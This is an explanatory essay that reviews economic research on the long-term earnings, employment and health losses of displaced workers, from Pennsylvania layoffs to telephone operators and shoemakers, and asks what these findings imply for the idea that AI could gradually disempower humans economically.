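# How permanent economic displacement is, and what that means for gradual human disempowerment

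## What would it mean for a displaced worker, a region or humanity to recover?

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer's demand for the work has gone, as when a factory closes or moves, a bank abolishes a department, or a workshop runs short of orders. People who quit or are fired for misconduct do not count as displaced. Displacement is common in a market economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that 7.4 million people in the United States were displaced between January 2023 and December 2025, of whom 3.3 million had held their job for at least three years. About two thirds of this last group had a job again by January 2026. Economists have followed such workers and the towns they live in for decades to find out whether they ever get back to where they were.

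Artificial intelligence has drawn new readers to those studies. Fortune (2026) reported that some economists now compare the rise of AI with the China shock, the surge of Chinese manufactured exports from the 1990s to about 2010 that put many American factory workers out of work. Some AI researchers have a larger worry, that humans could lose influence over economies, states and culture step by step, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces human participation. They call this gradual disempowerment.

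Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed human labor and thought. If AI does that work better or more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to look after people, and people have fewer ways to make them do so. Losing influence in one sphere then further weakens people's influence in the others, until the loss becomes "effectively irreversible".

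Part of this argument can be tested: the assumption that people whose work nobody wants any more will not find another place in the economy from which to earn and bargain. Displaced workers have faced this on a small scale, and there are good records of what happened to them. But in those episodes employers were still hiring other workers. If people failed to recover even then, that is a bad sign for a world in which employers want hardly anyone; if they recovered by moving into other jobs, that is weaker reassurance, because the theory is about a world in which those jobs have gone too. Lower pay is also not the same as lost influence, since a former steelworker on a guard's wage still votes, spends and pays taxes.

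### The benchmark

Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year when her plant closes. She earns less for several years, and ten years after the closure she earns $50,000 again. Over the same decade, the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs has risen from $50,000 to $60,000 (all figures are adjusted for inflation). She has regained her old pay, but she earns $10,000 a year, or 17 percent, less than she probably would have if the plant had stayed open.

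Economists call that second benchmark the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same worker or region without the shock. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it from a comparison group. In the simplest version, the effect of displacement is the change in displaced workers' earnings minus the change in comparison workers' earnings. For the woman in the example, that is zero minus $10,000, a loss of $10,000. Percentages need care because that loss is 17 percent of her counterfactual pay but 20 percent of her old pay, and researchers report it both ways.

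The choice of benchmark can greatly change a finding. In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used Pennsylvania payroll records to follow people who had left shrinking firms at the end of 1981. By 1986 these workers earned about $2,100 a year less than in the late 1970s, while workers with steady jobs earned about $3,100 more. Measured against what they would have earned without displacement, the displaced workers' loss was therefore about $5,200 a year, and a comparison with their old pay alone would miss more than half of it.

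The choice of baseline year also matters. Earnings at a failing firm tend to drop before the layoff, through lost overtime, temporary layoffs or cuts in real wages, and the Pennsylvania workers were already about $2,100 behind in the year they lost their jobs. Treating the last year at the old firm as "normal" therefore misses part of the loss.

Official statistics often use the old-pay benchmark because it needs no comparison group. In its 2026 survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about 49 percent of displaced workers who moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as in the lost job. But some of these workers are probably in the position of the woman with $50,000.

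A counterfactual estimate can mislead if firms let their weakest workers go first, because those workers might have fallen behind anyway and the researcher would blame the layoff. Payroll records make this hard to rule out, since they show that someone left but not why. Researchers usually address the problem by studying mass layoffs, which are large cuts in a firm's workforce where most of the people who leave did nothing to cause it. Jacobson and colleagues studied workers from firms whose employment had fallen at least 30 percent below its peak in the late 1970s. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted a mass layoff when at least 50 new claims for unemployment benefits were filed against one establishment within five weeks. Either definition will still include a few people who quit or were fired for cause.

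The estimated loss also depends on whom displaced workers are compared with. Workers who keep their jobs in a struggling firm often lose pay too, so comparing displaced workers with them makes displacement look milder. In Pennsylvania, this comparison lowered the estimated loss by about a fifth.

Scarring is a loss of earnings or employment that lasts long after a displaced worker has found a new job. The new job may pay less because the worker's skills were useful only to the old employer, because the new employer doesn't match a union wage, or because the worker has moved down the occupational ladder. In *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, Huckfeldt finds the losses mostly among people who move into lower-skill occupations. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) study firm closures in West Germany in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement*. They conclude that a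 minority of workers with catastrophic losses account for much of the average loss, so the average may not describe most displaced workers.

### Workers, places, generations and labor as a whole

So far, "recovery" has referred to one person's pay. It could equally refer to the place where she lives, the generation that enters work after her, or human labor in general, and one of these can recover without the others.

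To study regional recovery, American researchers mostly use the commuting zone, a group of counties within which most people both live and work. Whether a zone has recovered also depends heavily on the measure. Suppose a zone has 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them employed, and loses 5,000 jobs when its factories close. Fifteen years later it has 110,000 adults and 62,000 jobs. It has recovered by the number of jobs, which is higher than before the closures. But its employment rate, the share of adults with a job, has fallen from 60 percent to 56, and the number of adults without a job has risen from 40,000 to 48,000.

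New jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found in *Places versus people* that the number of jobs recovered in the commuting zones that Chinese imports hit hardest, largely because young people and immigrants took up new work there, but the original factory workers on average did not make up their losses. A region can recover by gaining new workers, while a displaced worker is limited by her trade, her age, and perhaps a mortgage and parents nearby. Workers can also do well by leaving a town that does not recover.

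A new generation has a similar advantage, since its members have not yet spent years learning a trade that is about to disappear. In the last century, American telephone companies replaced most of their operators, typically young women, with mechanical switching. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that later cohorts of young women were just as likely to work as earlier ones, because clerical and service jobs grew. But the women who were operators when the machines arrived were more likely, ten years later, to be in worse-paid occupations or out of work. Whether the labor market recovered therefore depends on whether recovery is judged by the later cohorts or by the displaced operators.

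A common measure for labor as a whole is the labor share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Statistical agencies often calculate it for only part of the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that the labor share in American business outside farming was 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

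Workers' total pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. If an economy's output doubles from 100 to 200 while labor's share drops from 60 percent to 40, workers' total income rises by a third, from 60 to 80. Kulveit and colleagues call the corresponding outcome relative disempowerment: people stay rich in absolute terms but carry less weight in the economy. Whether this counts as recovery again depends on the benchmark. Total income is the better measure of living standards, while labor's share is probably the better measure of influence.

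The reason is economic leverage, the influence people have because others need their work, taxes, spending or capital. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers. The journalist Jasmine Sun writes in *notes on AI, labor, and China* (jasmi.news) that many people in the AI industry expect ordinary people to lose economic leverage as their jobs go. A displaced worker can regain leverage by finding another employer who needs her, but labor as a whole has no other employer to turn to, so it keeps its leverage only if someone in the economy still needs people to do things.

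Recovery for a worker or a region also depends on demand for other kinds of human work. The operator's younger sister took an office job, and the steel town got a hospital, because that demand existed. If it fell everywhere at once, neither workers nor regions could recover in the usual ways.

Most displacement studies could not detect a fall that affected everyone equally, because they measure the gap between people or places that a shock hit hard and others that it hit lightly or not at all. If AI cut pay by a fifth for both displaced workers and the comparison group, the measured gap would be zero. Aggregate measures such as the labor share and the national employment rate can show a shared fall, but they have no comparison group, so it is much harder to tell what caused them to change.

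### Persistent, permanent, irreversible

People who write about displacement or AI use "permanent" loosely, but the argument over disempowerment depends on what the word means. A persistent loss lasts for years, a permanent loss never ends, and an irreversible loss is one people could not undo even if they tried.

Researchers who follow displaced workers for twenty years can show that losses persist, but not that they are permanent. Equitable Growth's *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers* describes workers who still earned 20 percent less than their counterparts after 15 to 20 years. Many claims of permanence rest on shorter follow-ups. Jacobson and colleagues called the Pennsylvania losses "seemingly permanent" based on about six years of earnings after the layoffs. To estimate the lifetime cost, they assumed that a loss of about $6,000 a year would continue until the workers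 turned 65. This was a reasonable guess, since the gap had stopped closing after the third year, but they had not observed the later years.

A study of whether a region recovered can reach the wrong answer if its data end too early. In the commuting zones that Autor and colleagues studied, most of the rapid job growth came after 2014. If their data had stopped in 2010, they would have seen no recovery in jobs. They describe the zones as still changing rapidly in 2019.

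The older a worker is, the less difference there is between a persistent loss and a permanent one. A man who loses his job at 45 and is still behind at 65 has no working years left in which to catch up, so for him the loss is permanent. As the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, quoted by jasmi.news, says, "the short run can be a lifetime." Towns and humanity as a whole have no retirement age, so twenty bad years don't settle whether they will recover.

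A loss can be permanent without being irreversible. A town might stay poor forever because no government ever chooses to spend money on it, even though a government with the will and the money could have ended its poverty. More years of data therefore would not settle whether a loss is irreversible. That requires examining whether the means of repair exist, who controls them, and whether they work when tried.

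*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if humanity loses both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and any realistic way to restore it. Handing decisions to AI systems is not enough, because people may still have the right to decide, something to replace the systems with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If machines did most of a country's work but its citizens could still vote to tax the machines' owners and have the tax collected, the country would have gone through enormous displacement but would not yet meet this definition.

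## Do workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs catch up?

On average, long-serving workers who lose their jobs in a mass layoff still earn less than similar workers five or ten years later. Economists disagree about how much less, because most studies compare laid-off workers only with people who never lose a job, and relaxing that restriction can cut the estimated loss by half or more.

### The standard design

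*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) introduced the method that most later studies follow. Its data cover the quarterly earnings of 5 percent of Pennsylvania's employees from 1974 to 1986, along with the size and industry of each worker's firm. The sample includes only people born between 1930 and 1959 who had been with one firm since at least 1974 and who earned some wages in every calendar year. Between 1980 and 1986, 9,568 of these people left their firm, most in their thirties or forties. Another 14,028 stayed throughout and formed the comparison group.

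Jacobson and colleagues analyzed the people who left in mass layoffs separately from the remaining leavers, many of whom had probably quit.

A plain comparison of average pay would confuse the layoff with other things. The leavers were about five years younger than the stayers and already earned about $2,500 a year less, and a deep recession was pushing everyone's pay around. The regression separates these influences by treating each worker's earnings in each quarter as a sum:

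yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βxᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

yᵢₜ is what worker i earned in quarter t. The worker effect αᵢ is constant for each person and absorbs lasting differences such as talent or schooling. The time effect γₜ absorbs booms and slumps that move everyone's pay, and xᵢₜ stands for age and sex. Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if the worker left the firm k quarters before quarter t and 0 otherwise, with negative values of k for the quarters before the departure. The last term, εᵢₜ, is the unexplained remainder. The results are the coefficients δₖ, each of which is the average gap between actual and expected earnings k quarters after the layoff.

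Suppose a man normally earned $6,000 a quarter, and the quarterly pay of comparable workers who kept their jobs has risen by $200 since his layoff. His expected pay is then $6,200, so if he actually earns $4,700, his gap is $1,500. The regression in effect averages these gaps over all workers at the same point relative to their layoff, so a worker laid off in 1981 and observed in 1984 is grouped with one laid off in 1982 and observed in 1985.

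The results follow a pattern labor economists call dip, drop and partial recovery. The Pennsylvania workers' earnings began to fall below expected levels about three years before they left, and in the last quarter before the layoff they earned about $1,000 less than expected. Their pay then dropped sharply and partly recovered, but the gap hardly narrowed after the third year. Six years after the layoff, they still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their old pay.

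This estimate depends on the assumption that, without the layoffs, the two groups' pay would have moved in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues tested this by checking for a gap five years before the layoffs, when there should have been none, and found a small one. The gap disappeared when they let each worker's pay follow its own trend, and the estimated long-run loss became slightly larger. Firms therefore do not seem to have singled out workers whose pay was already growing slowly.

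Among people who left healthier firms, earnings fell about half as much and recovered within three to five years. Some of them had presumably left for a better job, so the two groups are not fully comparable, but the difference suggests that changing employers is not enough by itself to cause a 25 percent loss.

The losses differed widely by industry. Five years after losing their jobs, workers from steel and other primary metals earned about $11,200 a year less than expected, and workers from finance and services about $2,530 less. In the published version of the study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) report that age and sex made little difference, while the kind of new job mattered more. Factory workers who left manufacturing earned 38 percent less than expected, and those who found another factory job earned 18 to 20 percent less. Among those who stayed in manufacturing, workers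 who returned to exactly the same industry did no better than the others, so knowledge of the industry cannot be the main thing they had lost.

### Recessions and countries

Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was an unusually bad place to lose a job because its steel industry was collapsing during a severe recession. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study the whole country. Its main figures cover men under 50 who had held the lost job for at least three years, according to the NBER's summary, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* (2012).

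Davis and von Wachter found that a man who lost his job in a mass layoff when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old earnings over the next twenty years. When unemployment was above 8 percent, he lost 2.8 years. These are present values, which discount later losses by 5 percent a year because money lost in the distant future matters less today. A man would lose about 1.4 years of earnings on this measure if he lost an amount equal to 11 percent of his old pay every year for twenty years. He would lose 2.8 years if the annual loss were a little over 22 percent.

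The earnings loss is about twice as large when many other people are also looking for work. Some of that difference may come from who gets laid off in a recession. Huckfeldt reports the same study's results by expansion and recession rather than by unemployment rate. Workers who lost their jobs in expansions lost 11.0 percent of the present value of their earnings, compared with 18.6 percent in recessions.

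Local conditions mattered in Pennsylvania as well. In 1982 and 1983 unemployment averaged 13.5 percent in Pittsburgh and 8.5 percent in Philadelphia, and workers laid off around Pittsburgh ended up about $700 a quarter further behind, even after adjusting for industry. But Jacobson and colleagues estimated that if the labor market had been as strong across the state as it was in Philadelphia, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 percent smaller.

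These findings are one reason to expect that losing a job to AI would harm workers more than an ordinary layoff does, because AI could displace many people at the same time. We can't use them to estimate how much greater the harm would be, because even at the bottom of these recessions about nine in ten Americans who wanted a job had one.

More recent American layoffs have left somewhat smaller gaps. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) studied people in Washington State who lost a job they had held for at least six years in a mass layoff between 2008 and 2010. In the quarter after the layoff, they earned 49 percent less than expected from their old pay. Five years later, they earned about 16 percent less than a stably employed comparison group. Lachowska and colleagues report that Couch and Placzek had found a loss of about 15 percent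 in Connecticut six years after layoffs around 2000.

The Washington figure of 16 percent covers only people who claimed unemployment benefits at some point. Everyone in the comparison group had been through a temporary layoff, which probably narrows the gap between the two groups. When people who never claimed benefits are included, the loss after five years is about 21 percent.

In Europe, the cost of losing a job depends heavily on the country. National studies often differ in method, but *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) applied one research design to payroll data from seven countries. Workers in Denmark and Sweden lost the least. Workers in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost three times as much, and those in France and Austria fell in between. The main reason was that laid-off workers in southern Europe were less likely to find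 another job at all.

The study shows that being laid off can cost a worker three times as much in one rich country as in another, so a large, lasting loss is not inevitable. But the study does not establish which Danish or Swedish institutions account for the smaller losses there, and countries differ in their employers and industries as well as in their policies.

### Who belongs in the comparison group?

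Everyone in the Pennsylvania comparison group kept the same job until 1986, and nobody could have known in 1980 who would. Krolikowski (2017), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, argues that choosing the group with hindsight exaggerates the cost of a layoff.

His simplest example, put into dollars, is an economy where every job pays $10 a week. Each week, every worker has a 15 percent chance of losing their job. Anyone who does loses that week's pay, then starts another $10 job the next week with the same 15 percent risk as everyone else. A layoff therefore costs the worker $10 and has no effect on later earnings.

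A researcher using the standard design would nevertheless find a permanent loss of $1.50 a week. After their first layoff, workers earn $8.50 a week on average, because they go unpaid 15 percent of the time. The researcher compares them with people who never lose a job and so earn $10 every week. The gap comes from the ordinary risk of losing a job, not from the first layoff. The comparison group earns the full $10 only because the researcher left out everyone who lost a job.

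Krolikowski then tried both approaches on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American households since 1968. His alternative compares people who lost a job in a given year with people who did not lose one that year, whatever happened to either group afterwards. Both methods showed an initial loss of around 30 percent. After ten years, the loss was still about 25 percent with the standard design, but under 5 percent with the alternative. With the alternative, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero from the eighth year on.

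Defenders of the standard design can argue that it was meant to capture what losing a job means for a whole career, not the effect of one layoff in isolation. Jacobson and colleagues defined the alternative to displacement as keeping the job indefinitely so that they could compare losses at different dates with a common standard. They knew that this would give larger estimates of the losses. According to Krolikowski, their 1993 book discusses the problem and mentions that about 35 percent of the workers in their sample experienced a displacement.

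Whether that answer justifies the method depends on the question. If a government wants to know what it would gain by preventing a particular layoff, Krolikowski's comparison is more suitable, because the workers whose jobs it saves will still face the usual risk of losing them later. If the question is how much worse off people are than they would be with secure jobs, the standard design makes more sense. But its results then partly reflect losses from job insecurity in general, so researchers should not present them as the damage done by a single layoff.

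A better defense is that one layoff often leads to another. In Krolikowski's data, the average chance of losing a job in any year was 4.5 percent, but it was above 10 percent in the first couple of years after a first job loss and took about ten years to return to normal. When a first layoff causes later ones, the losses from those later layoffs should count as part of its effect, but his alternative leaves them out. Krolikowski accepts this, and when he assumed that the first layoff caused all of the extra risk, his estimate of the loss after ten years rose to about 9 percent. Some people were probably at higher risk anyway, so he expects the true figure to lie between his two estimates.

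Lachowska and colleagues ran a similar check in Washington. They let the comparison group include people who kept their jobs through 2010 but might have left or lost them afterwards. This lowered the estimated earnings loss after five years from about 16 percent to about 8 percent. By this estimate, working hours had fully recovered, but hourly pay was still about 8 percent lower. The researchers regard the smaller earnings loss as a lower bound.

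The objection also applies less to the national figures than it might seem, because Davis and von Wachter required their comparison workers to stay with the same employer for only three years, not the whole period. Their method, which slightly understates the true loss in Krolikowski's simulations, still produced national estimates of 1.4 and 2.8 years of lost earnings.

The choice of comparison group cannot fully explain why the household survey gave such small long-run losses, because Krolikowski reports that the Davis and von Wachter method gives results close to his own when applied to the survey. The survey covers household heads between 18 and 65, and its definition of displacement includes people who were fired. The Social Security figures cover men with at least three years in the job who left during a mass layoff, and people who had held a job that long probably had more to lose.

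The familiar estimate of a 25 percent loss in yearly earnings probably overstates how much a single typical job loss reduces later earnings. But even after accounting for criticism of that estimate, long-serving workers in mass layoffs still lose a substantial amount, especially in hourly pay.

### The people behind the average

Another weakness of the standard design makes the losses look smaller. Studies often drop people who disappear from the payroll records, because researchers cannot tell whether they are unemployed or have retired, moved to another state or started a business. In Pennsylvania, about 20 percent of the long-serving workers who left their firms never appeared in the state's wage records again.

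Lachowska and colleagues tested how much their results changed when they included workers who had gone a year or more without earnings. Their main sample had 2,690 displaced workers, all of whom earned something in every year after the layoff. Another 1,509 had at least one year without recorded earnings. Adding them raised the earnings loss after five years to about 22 percent, counting only the quarters in which people earned something. The gap in employment rose even more. Displaced workers in the main sample were 3 percent less likely than the comparison group to have a job in a given quarter, compared with 18 percent in the larger sample. But only 26 of the 1,509 never had earnings in the state again.

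An average loss of 16 percent could mean that every displaced worker earns 16 percent less, or that four in five recover completely while the fifth earns 80 percent less. In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) found that most displaced workers recovered quickly, which is closer to the second case. They estimated what each worker would have earned without the layoff by combining the earnings of similar workers who had not lost a job.

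It was also hard to predict who would suffer the catastrophic losses. Workers' observable characteristics explained only a small part of the differences in losses, which varied greatly even among people displaced by the same employer. If this holds more generally, most displaced workers catch up and some never will, and a government would struggle to identify those who won't at the time of the layoff.

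### Why the losses last

Some workers lose because new technology has made their skills obsolete, but lasting losses also follow layoffs that have nothing to do with technology. The time it takes to find another job and work back up to a good one explains only part of these losses. Davis and von Wachter found that a standard model, in which unemployed people search for jobs and employed people keep looking for better ones, produces losses only a quarter as large as the real ones. The model also predicts that losses should hardly depend on the state of the economy, when in fact they roughly double in bad times.

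Most American payroll records include workers' earnings but not their hours. Employers in Washington State have to report hours as well, because the state uses them to decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits, so Lachowska and colleagues could split earnings into hours and hourly pay. In the quarter after the layoff, lost hours accounted for about three quarters of the lost earnings. Five years later, people were working almost as much as before, and about 70 percent of the remaining loss came from lower hourly pay.

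Unlike earnings, hourly pay barely recovered. It fell by about 13 log points at the time of the layoff and was still nearly 12 log points lower five years later (for changes of this size, a log point is roughly one percent). Most of the partial recovery in earnings therefore came from people working more hours again.

Five years after the layoff, workers who had spent only three or four years in the lost job had hourly pay only about one percent below the comparison group's, but they were still working well below that group's hours. Their total loss was about as large as the long-serving workers', but it came mainly from fewer hours rather than lower hourly pay. Lachowska and colleagues suggest that these workers could not get as much work as they wanted, while some long-serving workers may have chosen to work a little less because the pay was worse.

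People who have just started a job are often among the first laid off when their employer cuts back. Krolikowski describes earlier work by Ann Huff Stevens, who measured earnings losses from a worker's most recent displacement instead of the first. She concluded that repeated job losses explain much of why earnings stay low for so long after the first one. On this account, the first layoff does harm partly by moving people from secure jobs into insecure ones.

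**Lost employer premiums.** Some firms pay more than others for the same kind of worker, perhaps because they are more profitable and share some of the profit with their staff. Someone who is laid off from a higher-paying firm and moves to an ordinary one could lose that premium for the rest of their career.

To test this, Lachowska and colleagues first estimated how much of a pay premium each employer offered. They used 22.9 million yearly records of Washington workers and looked at people who changed jobs. If workers' pay tends to rise when they join a firm and fall when they leave it, the firm pays a premium. The researchers then compared the premiums at displaced workers' old and new employers.

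The employer's pay premium usually changed little. When the researchers sorted employers into five groups by premium, about 70 percent of displaced workers found a job with an employer in the same group or a more generous one, but they still took a pay cut. For the 30 percent who moved to a less generous group, the lost premium explained most of the fall in pay. Across all displaced workers, it accounted for only 17 percent of the loss in hourly pay after five years and about 9 percent of the loss in earnings. Lachowska and colleagues still report the 17 percent figure in their March 2026 revision.

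**Lost matches.** The same worker can be worth more to one employer than to another. A machinist may know the quirks of one plant's equipment, or a firm's pay scale may reward what she does well. Economists call the extra pay from such a fit a match effect. Lachowska and colleagues estimated it by taking a worker's pay in a particular job and subtracting the worker's usual pay level, the employer's premium, and the effects of the year and of time in the job.

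The loss of matches between workers and employers accounted for 57 percent of the fall in hourly pay after five years. Another 26 percent was a direct effect of displacement, which could include lost seniority or employers' suspicion of people who have been laid off. The direct effect was large at first and shrank over time, but the losses from matches did not shrink.

Lachowska and colleagues suggest that people who stay in a job for six years or more often do so because the fit is unusually good, which may explain why they don't find an equally good match even after five years of looking. Consistent with this, hourly pay almost fully recovered for workers with shorter tenure. But the match effect is what remains after accounting for everything else, so it shows that something about the old job was valuable without showing what it was.

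Older evidence counts against some of the alternative explanations. In Pennsylvania the losses appeared across many industries, so union wages in steel or car-making cannot explain all of them. Jacobson and colleagues also found that pay in the new jobs grew no faster than it would have in the old ones. If workers had mainly lost seniority or knowledge of one firm, their pay should have grown faster as they rebuilt these.

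Among German workers, by contrast, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining found that lost employer premiums explained almost the entire loss. Lachowska and colleagues report this result from a 2018 draft of the paper, which was published in 2023. When they applied the German study's sample rules and statistical model to the Washington data, premiums still explained little, which suggests that the two labor markets really do work differently. Lachowska and colleagues speculate that formal job training in Germany gives workers skills that many employers can use, so that less depends on the fit with one particular job.

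The contrast may extend beyond Germany. Bertheau and colleagues found that lost premiums explain a substantial part of the wage losses in all seven countries they studied. A study of Ohio by Moore and Scott-Clayton, which Lachowska and colleagues cite, also found that they explain only a small part. But Washington and Ohio are only two states, and lost premiums could explain a larger share of the losses for workers who lose jobs in an industry that pays unusually well.

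How much society loses in a layoff depends on why the displaced workers earn less afterward. The economist Robert Hall has pointed out that if workers were paid more than they produced and then find jobs at normal pay, they lose but the economy does not, because someone else keeps the money. If the layoff instead ends a good match between worker and employer, the worker produces less than before, and the economy loses too.

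The difference also matters for economic leverage. An employer premium is partly a share of the firm's profits that workers have managed to obtain, so workers who lose it lose a favorable bargain. When workers lose a good match, no other employer needs them quite as much as the old one did. In both cases they can still sell their labor, but at a lower price.

### Health

Losing a job can also shorten a worker's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania men from the 1970s and 1980s to national Social Security death records from 1980 to 2006, and found higher death rates among the displaced men. Like the earnings studies, they looked at long-serving workers who left firms that were cutting many jobs at once. This matters even more for health than for pay, because a man who is already ill may lose his job as a result,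 and in a simple comparison his death would look like an effect of the layoff.

This may be because displaced workers have less money and less stable jobs, retire earlier, and, in the United States, are less likely to have health insurance. The effect might be smaller in countries where health insurance does not depend on a job.

Krolikowski notes that most studies of health, divorce and children's schooling, including the mortality study, use the same kind of comparison group as the earnings studies. Some of the estimated harm may therefore reflect repeated job losses over a working life rather than a single layoff.

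Studies of earnings can miss such deaths. Jacobson and colleagues included only people who earned wages in every calendar year up to 1986, so their average earnings loss of 25 percent excludes a steelworker who lost his job in 1981 and died in 1983.

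## Is job loss to new technology more lasting than other job loss?

People who lose a job to new technology probably recover more slowly than other displaced workers. The most direct comparison suggests they fall about twice as far behind over ten years. But technology often shrinks an occupation slowly, through less hiring rather than layoffs, and in those cases the people already in it may lose little on average.

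### Losing a skill as well as an employer

When a bakery goes bankrupt, its bakers lose their employer, but other bakeries still need bakers. If every bakery instead buys a baking machine, the bakers' skill loses its value everywhere at once. They can train for something else, compete for the few baking jobs that remain, or take whatever work their other abilities qualify them for. Economists call it occupational downgrading when a worker ends up in an occupation that pays less or demands less skill.

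New technology can also hurt people who lost their jobs for other reasons. A secretary whose firm fails in a recession may find that other firms now want secretaries who know software she has never used. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used the skill requirements in nearly all online job advertisements to measure how much technology had changed each occupation. They estimated that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. Workers who lack the newly required skills move to lower-paying occupations where they can still use their old ones. In a summary of the study, Braxton and Taska attribute the result to workers who leave the occupations most exposed to technological change.

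The 45 percent is a share of the lost earnings, not of the layoffs. It does not necessarily conflict with the Washington State study, in which lost matches accounted for most of the fall in hourly pay. That category included whatever the other factors did not explain, so it probably includes some skills that had lost their value everywhere.

A skill can lose value even in a growing occupation. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) linked patents to individual workers' records and distinguished technologies that save labor from those that make workers more productive. Labor-saving technologies predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all kinds of workers. Technologies that make workers more productive raised employment and total pay in an occupation but predicted losses for its older or highly paid workers. In the paper's model, this happens because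 experienced workers' skills are partly specific to older technology.

### A direct comparison

In April 2026, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, studied whether technology makes job loss worse. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that they used surveys that had followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most, then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with people who lost jobs in other occupations.

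Over the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of the workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. For example, if earnings grew 20 percent for people who never lost a job, they would grow about 15 percent for other displaced workers and about 10 percent for those displaced by technology.

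The technology-displaced workers also took about a month longer to find a job, and their initial pay cut was more than 3 percent larger. Mei and Rindels attribute this mainly to occupational downgrading, since the new jobs tended to be more routine and require less analysis and interaction with people. In a recession, the gap in time spent unemployed widened by about three weeks.

The 10-point gap probably exaggerates the harm because it is open to Krolikowski's objection to comparing displaced workers with people who never lose a job. The 5-point gap avoids that problem because everyone in both groups had lost a job. But Mei and Rindels classified people by occupation, not by the cause of the layoff. A typist whose employer went bankrupt after a fraud would count as displaced by technology, and an accountant whose firm replaced her with software might not. Such errors would tend to make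 the two groups look more alike, which would understate the effect. Workers in declining occupations may also have less schooling or live in weaker regions, which could make technology look more harmful than it is.

Younger, college-educated and urban workers had cumulative losses about half as large as those of other workers displaced by technology, because they changed occupations more readily and moved into more analytical work. But even people who lost a job to technology between the ages of 25 and 35 bought homes later and accumulated less wealth.

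### Telephone operators

Mei and Rindels had to infer from occupations who had lost a job to technology. The cause is clear for telephone operators. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, introduced mechanical switching one city at a time, and in most smaller cities the whole system changed over at once. Feigenbaum and Gross compared operators in cities that had switched with operators in cities that had not, and compared both with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods. Many of the women had married and changed their names by the next census ten years later, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find them.

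When a city switched, the machine replaced most of the workforce. Women who had been operators before the switch were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators at the next census. That reduced the share who stayed by about a third, since most young women left the job within ten years anyway.

Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job ten years later, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Among former operators who still worked, those from cities that had switched were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less. The census did not ask about wages until 1940, so this figure is based on each occupation's typical pay and would not include pay cuts for women who kept the same kind of job.

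Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back at the telephone company and 33 had jobs in other industries, but many had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a city switched, but the next cohort was as likely to work as earlier ones. The 16- to 20-year-olds did end up in occupations that paid about 2 percent less on average, partly because many went into restaurant work. Wages within occupations do not seem to have fallen, though the data are too imprecise to rule out a 10 percent drop.

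### Shoemakers in two countries

In 1860 the United States had more than 130,000 shoemakers, about 2 percent of its workers, and most made shoes by hand for local customers. The McKay stitcher, which factories began using in 1861, let a less skilled worker sew on soles 60 times as fast. Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, followed the shoemakers and their sons through the census for up to forty years.

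The patent owner licensed the machine in only a few places, so in 1870 there were about 700 stitchers in just 15 counties. Other shoemakers faced more competition where railroads could bring factory shoes to their customers cheaply. Cockriel checked whether shoemakers in these places did worse relative to other craftsmen in the same county, such as carpenters. This helps separate the machine's effect from that of the Civil War and the growth of New England industry, which affected other craftsmen too.

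Almost 70 percent of shoemakers in the most exposed counties left the trade within ten years, compared with about 54 percent in the least exposed. The shoemakers were no more likely than other craftsmen to move away. In the counties that had the machines, 19 percent of the original shoemakers worked in shoe factories by 1870, for less than they had earned as artisans, and many soon left. Others became laborers or farmers. Among men with enough property for the census to record, shoemakers in highly exposed counties owned about 16 percent less than they otherwise would have, a loss equal to 1.3 years of a shoemaker's wages.

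Cockriel puts the total loss for the most exposed tenth of shoemakers at up to 2.2 years of wages. He inferred this from how many men left the trade, because he could not observe it directly. Changing occupation is costly, so if many men do it anyway, their old trade must have become much less valuable. The estimate therefore depends on how well his model captures the cost of switching. Massachusetts shoemakers had also begun leaving the trade before the stitcher arrived. When Cockriel excluded that state, the estimated effect on leaving shrank by about a third, but the effect on property stayed the same.

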